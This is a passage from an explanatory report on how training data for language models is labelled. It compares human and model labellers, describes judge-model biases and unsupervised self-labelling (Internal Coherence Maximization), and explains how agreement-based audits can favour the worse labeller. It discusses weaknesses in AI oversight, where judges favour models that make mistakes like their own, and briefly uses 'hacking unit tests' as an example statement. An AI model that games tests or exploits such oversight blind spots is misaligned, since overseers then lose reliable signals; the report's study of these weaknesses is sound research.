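A better judge and better answers alone brought no improvement. Ettinger and colleagues think this was because the new answers were all so good that they differed little in quality. Scores rose once the team deliberately made the rejected answers worse. Combining these pairs with the judged pairs worked best, but none of the benchmarks tests whether a model gives in to a mistaken user. Judged pairs are safer in that respect. Used alone, they caused less than half of the increase in this behaviour that Blank and colleagues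 measured with the full dataset.

Judge models have their own biases, including one towards longer answers. In a fifth of the judged pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The Olmo team therefore kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by no more than 100 tokens. This lowered some benchmark scores at first, but the resulting model, which gave shorter answers, did better after reinforcement learning.

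Judges also favour answers from models like themselves. Earlier studies found that they prefer their own output, so public rankings often exclude the model that does the judging. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* shows that this precaution is not enough. Nine judges marked free-text answers to exam questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answer. A Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

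Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, regardless of who had built them. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and a judge's score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and it was generally weaker for larger judges.

A reference answer should help the judge, because the judge can compare against it and rely less on its own beliefs. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning gave the judge one for some chat prompts. A rubric written by an expert helps in a similar way, by splitting one broad verdict into several narrow ones. For open-ended chat, Olmo 3's judge had neither. The judge was usually Qwen3 32B, which had also written many of the preferred answers in the previous stage, so the student had already moved towards the judge's style before the judge scored it.

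### Five people or one model

A model can be more accurate than any available person and still give worse labels than a group. Suppose five people each label an example correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that at least three are right is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84.$$

A model that is right 80% of the time is more accurate than each of the human labellers but less accurate than their vote. Asking the model five times doesn't improve its accuracy if it makes the same errors each time.

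People also share some of their mistakes. Suppose one example in five contains something that fools all five labellers, and each labeller is right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each person is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority vote is now right only about 79% of the time, slightly less often than the model. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers likewise misjudged many of the same sentences.

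Developers could poll several different models, but those may share mistakes as well. Error consistency measures this in the same way as Cohen's kappa, with two models agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong. Two models with 80% accuracy and independent errors are both right or both wrong on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of questions. If the observed figure is 90%, their error consistency is

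$$\frac{0.90 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.69,$$

where 1 means that they always fail on the same questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* refines this measure to take account of which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The models date from 2025 or earlier and the questions were multiple-choice, so today's models may differ. If the trend has continued, a panel of the best models offers less protection than its size suggests.

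The same paper gives a reason to choose a labelling model for its differences from the student as well as its accuracy. In its weak-to-strong experiments, students trained on the teacher's labels correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the teacher got right but that the same students would have got wrong even after training on ground truth. They had therefore learned something from the teacher that they did not already know, which helps explain why the gains depend on how well teacher and student complement each other.

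### Sending each example to a person or a model

People and models fail on different examples, so a developer could label data more accurately by sending each example to whichever will judge it better. In the study by Shi and colleagues, a perfect router would have been right on 78% of items, compared with 65.3% for Claude Sonnet alone.

In practice, a router has to estimate which labeller each example needs, usually from how uncertain the model is. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds. It sends the least uncertain examples to a fast, cheap model, the middle group to a slower reasoning model and the most uncertain to a person. It sets the thresholds using an upper confidence bound on the error rate, so that the share of wrong labels stays below a chosen limit with high probability. In tests on common benchmarks, it reduced labelling costs by 78.51%.

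An uncertainty score doesn't measure whether a person will do better than the model, and it misses the model's confident mistakes. The limit on errors keeps those mistakes rare on average, but they may still follow a pattern that a student can learn. A developer can look for such patterns by also sending people a random sample of the confident labels.

In other arrangements, the model labels first. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of how language models help choose and label data, describes one in which a model writes a label and an explanation, a separate verifier scores the label, and people redo some of the poor ones. People can also label a few examples to guide the model, but the survey warns that such examples can constrain it too much, so that it favours labels close to the ones it has seen. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a suite of reward models trained on preferences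 that people and models labelled together. The labelling models received almost the same guideline as the human annotators, plus up to eight labelled pairs as examples. Later in the project, models with web search handled the more complex tasks.

Evidence is mixed on whether labels from language models are as good as human ones. Lambert reports that academic studies find little difference for preference labels. But *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which concerns labelling for online shops, cites a benchmark of several tasks in which models trained on labels from language models consistently did worse than models trained on human labels. The answer probably depends on the task and how recent the labelling model is. A developer can check for a particular project by having people label a small sample and comparing their labels with the model's.

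### What laboratories still buy from people

Laboratories are spending more on human experts. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, which relays a report based on a financial document. Roughly two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to its contractors, which would be about $400 million for that half-year. The company also plans to open an office in Asia and sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

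Much of this money pays for work very different from choosing between two chatbot answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature about people who train AI to do their own jobs, follows a former journalist given the pseudonym Katya. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what makes an answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. The feature explains that a computer can test whether code runs, but no objective test shows whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write standards that can serve as such a test.

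People still do ordinary labelling. Katya's next project was to rate real conversations on whether the chatbot had followed instructions and struck the right tone. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. Specialists get the best-paid work, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered lawyers $400 an hour.

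The Chinese market has moved the same way. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes a shift among the country's data companies from simple labels to tasks, simulated work environments and the programs that check the results. A record of someone using an application can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a record of a complete piece of work can cost about 10,000 yuan.

High prices show that laboratories expect the data to be useful, but a measured improvement would be stronger evidence. Buyers have begun training models with and without a dataset to measure what it adds, and they blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. 虎嗅 also relays reports that some suppliers have experts endorse model-generated data. If so, a laboratory that pays for an expert's judgement may be getting the judgement of another model instead.

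## Training data a model labels for itself

A base model can also label its own training data, without a person or a second model. In *unsupervised elicitation*, the developer supplies only the questions. The model produces the labels, and training on them draws out what it already knows. If this works well enough, the developer doesn't need to filter or repair a weak supervisor's labels. The best-known method is *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*.

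### Labels that predict one another

A base model often does no better than chance on a true-or-false question when the prompt contains nothing else. It does better when the prompt also contains similar questions with their labels, because these show what kind of judgement the developer wants. ICM therefore looks for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the *mutual predictability* is

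$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

Labels that all follow one idea the model knows, such as mathematical correctness, get a high score. But so do labels that are all "True", which are very easy to predict and useless. ICM therefore also counts the contradictions in the labels, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, using simple rules. For example, two different answers to the same mathematics problem can't both be right, and answer A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The full score is

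$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D),$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 50.

### An example with four statements

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. The next table scores four possible labellings, using invented probabilities.

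| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | $\alpha\mathcal{P}$ | $\mathcal{I}$ | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21 | 0 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71 | 0 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.30 | −241 | 0 | −241 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10 | 4 | −14 |

The third labelling scores badly because no single idea explains approving of both honesty and hacking tests. The first two are each consistent, but their labels are opposite. ICM chooses the first only because the model already associates "harmless" with honesty and correct code. If the model associated the word with their opposites, ICM would choose the second.

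With these numbers, calling everything true scores best despite the contradictions, because the penalty for them is small. Wen and colleagues found that maximising $U$ alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also removes them directly.

### The search

Even 100 true-or-false questions have more possible labellings than a computer could ever try, so ICM builds up a good one gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and resolve any contradictions among them.
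2. Pick another example, usually an unlabelled one that a consistency rule connects to a labelled one. The search can also return to a labelled example and correct it.
3. Give the example the label that the model finds most probable, given all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it changes $U$ by a negative amount $\Delta$, keep it with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on.

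A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted when $T$ is 10, but only 14% when $T$ is 1. Accepting some bad changes early on helps the search escape a poor start. In one test, Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, and final accuracy fell only moderately. The search took between two and four steps per example on average. The developer then fine-tunes the model on the finished labels or puts them in its prompt.

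### Results on questions with known answers

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter model for the GSM8K school mathematics problems and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and the Alpaca task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chat answers. In the gender task, the model sees two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and has to pick the man's. The table gives the model's accuracy on test questions after it learned from each set of labels.

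| Task | Labels from the dataset | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1% (ground truth) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (ground truth) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person's choice) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Author gender | 80.5% (ground truth) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

The models' own labels worked almost as well as ground truth and better than GPT-4o's labels, even though each GPT-4o label combined ten votes. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human labels used to train GPT-4o may limit how well it judges chat answers.

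The gender task is a direct test of weak human supervision. Five annotators, all native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience, labelled only 60% of a test sample correctly. On the 48 examples they labelled for the model's prompt, their accuracy was 53.8%, barely better than chance. A model prompted with those labels did much worse than one that used its own.

On Alpaca, Wen and colleagues took the majority vote of four people as the correct answer, so the result shows that the model's own labels predicted a group's choice better than training on individuals' choices did. The training data had only one human label per comparison, and paying for several might have closed the 2.5-point gap.

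### How hard the tests were

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, that much simpler methods do nearly as well on the same data. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labelled example brought the base model within one percentage point of its accuracy with several correctly labelled examples, so the model evidently needed to see only the form of the task. On GSM8K, accuracy was about 61% with random labels and about 68% with correct ones. Most of this gap closed with *bootstrapping*, in which the model labels some examples and those labels go into the prompt when it labels the next batch.

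These results support the idea that the models already had the relevant knowledge, but they also make matching ground truth on these tasks less impressive. Ground truth was more useful when Shrivastava and colleagues used the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets, which are more than ten times larger. Fine-tuning on the datasets' own labels improved by about ten points, while the simple methods gained less and some fell to near chance. The researchers did not test ICM at that scale.

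In the TruthfulQA experiment, some of the ground truth may have leaked into a method that was supposed to use none, because the consistency rule depended on which answers share the same true label. Suppose a question about European cities has four wrong answers, and the model can recognise only one of them as wrong. The rule gives all four the same label, so the model gets all of them right.

Shrivastava and colleagues also could not reproduce two of the results with the published code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On author gender, it rose to about 65%, then fell to 60%. A developer without ground truth would not have known when to stop the search. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems, although at least two later teams have used ICM successfully on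 other data.

ICM also takes a lot of computation. Each step recomputes the probability of every existing label, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter Llama took hours on four high-end graphics chips, whereas bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

### Why random mistakes do more harm here

The models' own labels contained mistakes, but they worked better than equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. Wen and colleagues added random mistakes to correct labels until their accuracy matched that of the ICM labels. Models prompted with the altered labels did substantially worse on every task.

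Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same with questions about public opinion. They altered ICM's labels at random while keeping their accuracy within half a percentage point of the original. This lowered performance by about eight points on two sets of survey questions. On one set, the altered labels were no more useful than no examples.

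Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. Suppose a model wrongly believes that sugar makes children hyperactive. ICM will probably label that claim "True", along with other claims the model believes. The label is wrong, but it still follows the pattern of marking claims as true when the model believes them. A random mistake, such as labelling "Paris is in France" as false, would break that pattern and make it harder for the model to infer what the labels mean. A prompt holds at most a few hundred examples, so such conflicts don't average out as they might in a large training set.

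In the 2023 weak-to-strong experiments, systematic errors did more harm than random ones because the student could learn new mistakes from its teacher. When a model labels its own training data, the mistakes in the labels are mostly ones it would have made anyway. Training on those labels does little damage, but it also doesn't correct the model's existing mistakes.

### An assistant trained without human labels

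Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant from the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. Chat examples are too long for many to fit into one prompt, so they changed the algorithm. They split the data into parts, fine-tuned the model on all but one part, and used the fine-tuned model to relabel the part left out. They repeated this for the other parts.

The base model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, judging which was more "helpful, harmless, and honest". The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning over 250,000 episodes. The two assistants got about the same average score. The one trained on the model's own labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, up to 2.5 times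 as fast on chat tasks.

The scores came from the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, and the paper reports no human comparison of the two assistants. A reward model from the same developer may share some of Claude 4 Sonnet's preferences, including mistaken ones. The result shows that ICM can produce an assistant that scores well on a good production reward model, which is weaker evidence than a blind comparison by experts would be.

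Wen and colleagues got more mixed results when they tested the reward models themselves on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs where the better answer is known. The reward model trained on 5,000 of Claude 4 Sonnet's own labels did 6% better than the one trained on 512 human labels, but on average worse than the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On the two hardest parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models were close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. People evidently supplied something that the model could not work out for itself.

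For the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the model's own labels did slightly better than the same number of human ones. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues' announcement of an earlier version, also reports that a Haiku assistant trained this way beat its human-supervised counterpart, again with another Claude model as the judge. If human labels become less useful as models improve, they should have done worse with the stronger model. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and Wen and colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human labels once models are far better than people at the task.

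### Predicting opinions and moral judgements

ICM can also produce labels that describe what a group of people thinks. Mahbub and colleagues had a Llama model infer how people from 13 countries, or supporters of American political parties, would answer survey questions. They then put these inferred answers in the prompt of a chat model, which predicted the group's majority answer to new questions. The chat model was right 71.7% of the time for countries and 81.9% for parties, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% when the prompt contained real survey answers instead.

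The results were weaker for some groups, perhaps because the pretraining data contains less text by them. For Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, the three countries with the worst results, Mahbub and colleagues looked up the true answers to the questions on which the model was least certain. They fixed these labels and ran the search again. Four such labels raised accuracy for Nigeria by about 33 points, to 70%. With labels for four randomly chosen questions, accuracy was 42%. They conclude that the human labels had corrected systematic errors in the inferred opinions. All these tests used a single random seed, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

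Moral judgements gave similar results. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) applied ICM to four base models and compared the labels with people's judgements of everyday situations. On the Norm Bank collection, at least 81% of the labels agreed with people's judgements for every model. On the ETHICS collection, fine-tuning on ICM labels matched fine-tuning on human labels for most tasks. The hardest task was judging which of two experiences is more pleasant, where ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B only from 52% to 60%, compared with 65% to 86% on commonsense morality.

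Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM reduced social bias. Their test contains 8,094 statements that a particular group has, or should have, some human right, and failing to affirm the right counts as an error. ICM's error rate was 4.1%, compared with 9.85% for chat models. But the correct answer is always to affirm, and identical labels are very easy to predict from one another, so ICM's tendency toward uniform labels may explain part of the improvement.

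In all these cases, the model predicts judgements that many people have already expressed in writing. Researchers can check the predictions with a survey, but the predictions don't determine what Nigerians think. If Nigerians' opinions change, a base model trained on older text will keep producing the old answers, however consistent those answers are with one another.

### A hidden preference for poems about the sun

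Wen and colleagues designed one task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun". That poem always counted as the better one. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

The model could recognise the word "sun", but its idea of a good poem gave it no reason to look for that word. Wen and colleagues say that ICM can draw out only concepts *salient* to the model, meaning ones that readily come up when it reads the task. A label that sets a target depends on what somebody wants, and a model can't discover an unusual preference by making its own labels consistent with each other.

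The person could solve this problem with one sentence of instructions or a few labelled pairs. For this reason, Wen and colleagues write that ICM does not remove the need for human input, such as a task description or a constitution. They suggest using it within Constitutional AI to label which of two answers better follows the written principles. People would still have to check that the model understood the principles as intended.

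### Cues that are easier to notice than the truth

The failure in the poem test is harmless, because a developer who tried the labels would soon notice they were random. It would be worse if a model chose a clear, consistent pattern other than the one the developer wanted. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

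They tested bootstrapping, but not ICM itself or any method that fine-tunes the model. Bootstrapping was the most similar to ICM of the methods they tested, and earlier work had found that it produces labels of similar accuracy with much less compute. They also tested plain prompting and several *probes*, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. One of these, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the activations along which "yes" and "no" to the same claim get opposite and confident scores. Another uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the two answers differ most. An easy-to-hard probe learns from correct labels on an easy task, in this case statements about which of two numbers is larger.

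In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to each GSM8K problem. The researchers added a sentence in which a professor gives the answer from a randomly chosen solution. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and a different verb tense by less than two. The professor's opinion lowered accuracy the most, probably because it is the most salient cue to the model.

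The fact-checking test used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the website PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for whether it is accurate and another for whether it leans left or right, and the two are unrelated. Every method found political leaning when the prompt was about leaning, but almost every method still sorted the statements mainly by leaning when the prompt was about accuracy. A developer who trained on the accuracy labels these methods produced would get a model that treats one side's claims as true.

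An unsupervised probe can separate statements into two groups without showing which group is true. The researchers used ground truth, which a real project would lack, to choose whichever way of labelling the groups was more accurate.

Unbalanced data was a smaller and less predictable problem. When every solution in the GSM8K training set was correct, the CCS and PCA probes did significantly worse than with a balanced set. When every solution was wrong, they did as well or better, which surprised the researchers. Real data is often unbalanced because a good model's answers are mostly correct, and nobody can measure the imbalance without labels.

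The last test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the opinions. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the spread in the scores came from the mathematics:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

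Here $G$ is the set of scores on the mathematics, $P$ is the set on the political opinions, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. The result is 50% if the two sets of scores look the same, and 90% if they have the same average but the mathematics scores have nine times the variance. Every method without true labels for the task stayed below 60%, even those that separated right and wrong mathematics well. The models were about as confident about how a society should treat gun ownership as about arithmetic.

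### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more reliable. One was to combine 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some would track the truth even if the most noticeable pattern did not. On LIAR, only combinations of PCA probes followed accuracy more than political leaning.

The other was to add correct labels from an easy task. A probe can learn from both the easy labels and the unlabelled hard questions, or several probes can be combined, with weights based on the easy task. The easy labels should rule out patterns such as political leaning, which don't help with an easy task like comparing two numbers.

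Both remedies helped in some tests, but neither worked reliably. For example, one combination of PCA probes weighted by the easy task was worse at distinguishing correct mathematics from incorrect.

It is still unknown whether ICM would fail in the same way. It searches more thoroughly than bootstrapping, but it also rewards labels that the model can predict from one another, and labels based on political leaning or on what most people believe would fit that description very well. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such methods may fail wherever a wrong human belief is both consistent and salient to the model. Removing the human labellers does not remove their errors, because the model has already learned those errors from human writing.

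### What coherence can guarantee

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why labels that fit together are often accurate. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of them together:

$$\chi = \log_2 P(y_1) + \log_2 P(y_2 \mid y_1) + \log_2 P(y_3 \mid y_1, y_2) + \dots$$

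This is close to ICM's mutual predictability, except that each answer depends only on the earlier ones instead of on all the others.

In their example, 30% of imaginary diners put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Mustard is the most popular choice for burgers and ketchup for chips, each at 35%, but only 17.5% of diners choose that combination. If a model answers each question separately, its answers are mustard for burgers and ketchup for chips. The most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise for both, which is also the pair most likely to be completely right.

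Coherent answers are also easy to compress. A set of answers with coherence $\chi$ takes about $-\chi$ bits to describe, so the mayonnaise pair needs 1.7 bits and the mustard and ketchup pair 2.5. Statisticians often prefer short explanations because they are less likely to fit the data by accident, a practice called *regularisation*. Qiu and colleagues prove a bound of this kind. If $N$ randomly chosen answers have been checked against ground truth, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the accuracy on all the questions differs from the accuracy on the checked ones by at most

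$$\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi + \log_2 e + \log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With 10,000 checked answers and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 10 percentage points for a set of answers that takes 100 bits to describe, and about 32 points for a set that takes 1,000 bits.

The bound needs checked answers, so it does not show that coherence alone leads to the truth. Without checked answers, the theory relies on the pretrained model, whose training on human text takes the place of supervision. The true answers must be more coherent, by the model's own probabilities, than the answers it would typically give. If they are not, Qiu and colleagues accept that the search may settle on coherent but false answers. They also prove that a prior close to the real source of the answers gives the best worst-case guarantee of this type, which is a reason to use a pretrained model. They stress that this does not mean coherence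 works better in practice than other forms of regularisation, since they have not compared it with them.

Their experiments show that revising answers for coherence too many times can reduce accuracy. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 GSM8K problems to make them more coherent. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds, but accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%. Some of that difference comes from picking the best of 40 noisy results, and the rest suggests that many runs became less accurate after about 20 rounds.

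In a test that the researchers call lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its answers to 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones. By the end, the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

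## Whether weak human supervision justifies labelling by models

Human labels are often wrong, and models can now label training data for other models or for themselves. This invites an argument for letting models take over the labelling:

1. On some tasks, people judge less accurately than a model could.
2. Less accurate labels produce worse models.
3. On those tasks, the labels an available model gives are more accurate than the labels people give.
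4. Therefore, models should label the training data for those tasks.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, nearly make this argument in full. They write that superhuman agents will need "superhuman feedback", because human performance may limit a reward model trained on human preferences. In their experiment, Llama 2 70B scored its own answers and trained on the scores for three rounds. It then beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. But a model also judges the answers on that leaderboard, so the result doesn't show that Llama's feedback was better than human feedback.

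*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) similarly expects that training systems beyond human level will need data that does "not rely primarily on human inputs", although it notes that self-rewarding models begin with a small set of examples written by people. Wen and colleagues designed Internal Coherence Maximization for tasks where good human supervision is difficult or impossible to get.

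The argument for using model labels is strongest when the labels report facts, the human labellers had the best available help, and the developer has checked both human and model labels against the correct answers. People could still write the instructions and check samples. The argument also gets stronger over time, because models keep improving and unaided people don't. If a model makes fewer mistakes than people, and a student model wouldn't learn those mistakes more easily than human ones, there is little reason to keep paying for human labels.

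### What people's weakness implies

People are worse than models at some judging tasks, such as checking facts online, but human experts did far better than models at judging executives' decisions. Human supervision is therefore weaker only on particular tasks, and a developer has to establish for each task whether models judge better.

Even where people are weak supervisors of a model, better labels may not be available. The model may use only part of its knowledge when it labels data, so its labels can be worse than the ones people give.

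### When worse labels train a better model

Suppose people choose the better of two answers 70% of the time and their mistakes are random. A model chooses correctly 90% of the time, but it is always wrong when the better answer contains a table. With enough data, a student trained on the people's labels can average out their mistakes and get nearly every comparison right. The same student trained on the model's labels would learn to make the same mistake about tables and stay at about 90%, so in this case the less accurate labels produce the better student.

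Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while model-made preference data has little noise but more bias. This probably understates the bias in human data, since people also share biases, such as a preference for long answers. Where people's mistakes are as systematic as a model's, accuracy becomes a better guide to which labels to use.

Correcting a model's known biases requires knowing what the right answers look like. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests a correction for a judge's preference for long answers. The correction helped on LLMBar, a benchmark where the human verdicts did not favour long answers. On SummEval, a set of summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to get higher scores, so the correction removed useful information and reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge found from 52% to 43%.

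The weak-to-strong experiments also weaken the premise that bad labels make bad models, because students often outperformed the teachers that labelled their data. This result supports keeping imperfect human labels, and selecting or repairing them, at least as much as it supports replacing them. The low recovery on ChatGPT's preference data shows that weak labels can hurt a student's performance, but not that a model would supply better labels than people.

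### Whether the model's labels are better

A task that is hard for people may be just as hard for models. For *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), people and models labelled evaluative language. The human annotators had trained for a semester, with homework and group discussions, though none was a native speaker of English. The researchers considered neither set of labels reliable enough to train a classifier, because agreement was too low. They recommend checking for every new task whether a model does better than trained non-experts. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) describes mixed results from earlier research. Models matched or beat crowd workers at labelling emotions, for example, but relied on superficial cues when labelling hate speech and sarcasm.

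A model can also look dependable because its verdicts rarely change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven model judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence, then edited the claims. People decided which edits mattered. Some changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed what the claim asserted, for instance from saying that a method "may improve performance in this basin" to saying that it improves performance in all basins.

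When the researchers set the judges to be about equally stable, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the stylistic edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. They were also better at noticing when a claim had become broader than when it had become more certain. A developer who tested these judges only for consistency would have thought them excellent. Chen and colleagues point out that a measurement can be perfectly consistent, like that of a thermometer stuck at one reading, without responding to changes in what it is meant to measure.

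### An audit that picks the worse labeller

To find out whether a model labels better than people, a developer needs a standard to compare both with, and often the only one available is more human labels. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers adopted model verdicts for reward modelling and data filtering once those verdicts matched human judgements well enough on many open-ended tasks. Matching human judgements is a sensible test when people are reliable, but developers replaced human labellers because they were unreliable.

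Suppose people give the right yes-or-no label 70% of the time. One model copies them perfectly, including their mistakes. It agrees with them on every example and is right 70% of the time. Another model is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. It agrees with them when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66.$$

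An audit by agreement gives the copying model 100% and the better model 66%, so it picks the worse labeller.

Bringing in different people for the audit may or may not help. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) cites a statistical test by Calderon, Reichart and Dror for deciding whether a model can replace an annotator, which checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that annotator does. If $r$ is the correlation between two people's mistakes, and each is right 70% of the time, they agree on a share

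$$0.58 + 0.42\,r$$

of the examples. A model that copies one person agrees with the other equally often. When their mistakes are independent, that is 58%, and the better model wins with 66%. But the copying model wins as soon as $r$ exceeds about 0.19. People who all favour longer answers, or who all miss the same kind of error, could easily exceed that.

Agreeing with people moderately often takes little skill. Chen and colleagues found that simple rules based only on superficial features of the answers reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of comparisons between chatbots.

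The audit problem occurs in dentistry. Apical periodontitis is an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and an ordinary X-ray often doesn't show it. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reports that one commercial AI system found 92.3% of the cases that dentists had identified on the same X-rays. The system found only 47.9% of the cases shown by three-dimensional scans, which reveal much more of the disease. In 34 of the 44 studies reviewed, the reference labels came from people reading the same image as the AI, or the labels' origin was unclear.

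### Correcting for an imperfect standard

Medical researchers have long had to evaluate new tests against older, imperfect ones. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference usually distorted the measured difference between two tests only slightly. The distortion was strong when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. The same situation arises when human labels are used to compare a model that copies people with one that doesn't.

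If the errors are independent, a simple calculation can recover the truth. In the yes-or-no example, the corrected accuracy is

$$\frac{\text{agreement} - 0.3}{0.4},$$

which turns the better model's 66% back into 90%. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, describe a case where this kind of correction made a large difference. A cell test for precancerous changes appeared to detect 65% of cases when compared with biopsies. Once the researchers allowed for the biopsies' own errors, the estimate rose to 89%.

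Their simulations also show that the correction fails when the new test and the reference tend to make the same mistakes. For the model that copies people, the formula gives an accuracy of 175%, which is impossible, so the error is obvious. A model that only partly copies people is more dangerous because its estimated accuracy can look plausible. If a model is right 70% of the time and shares enough human mistakes to agree with people on 68% of examples, the formula gives it an accuracy of 95%, which ranks it above the model that is right 90% of the time.

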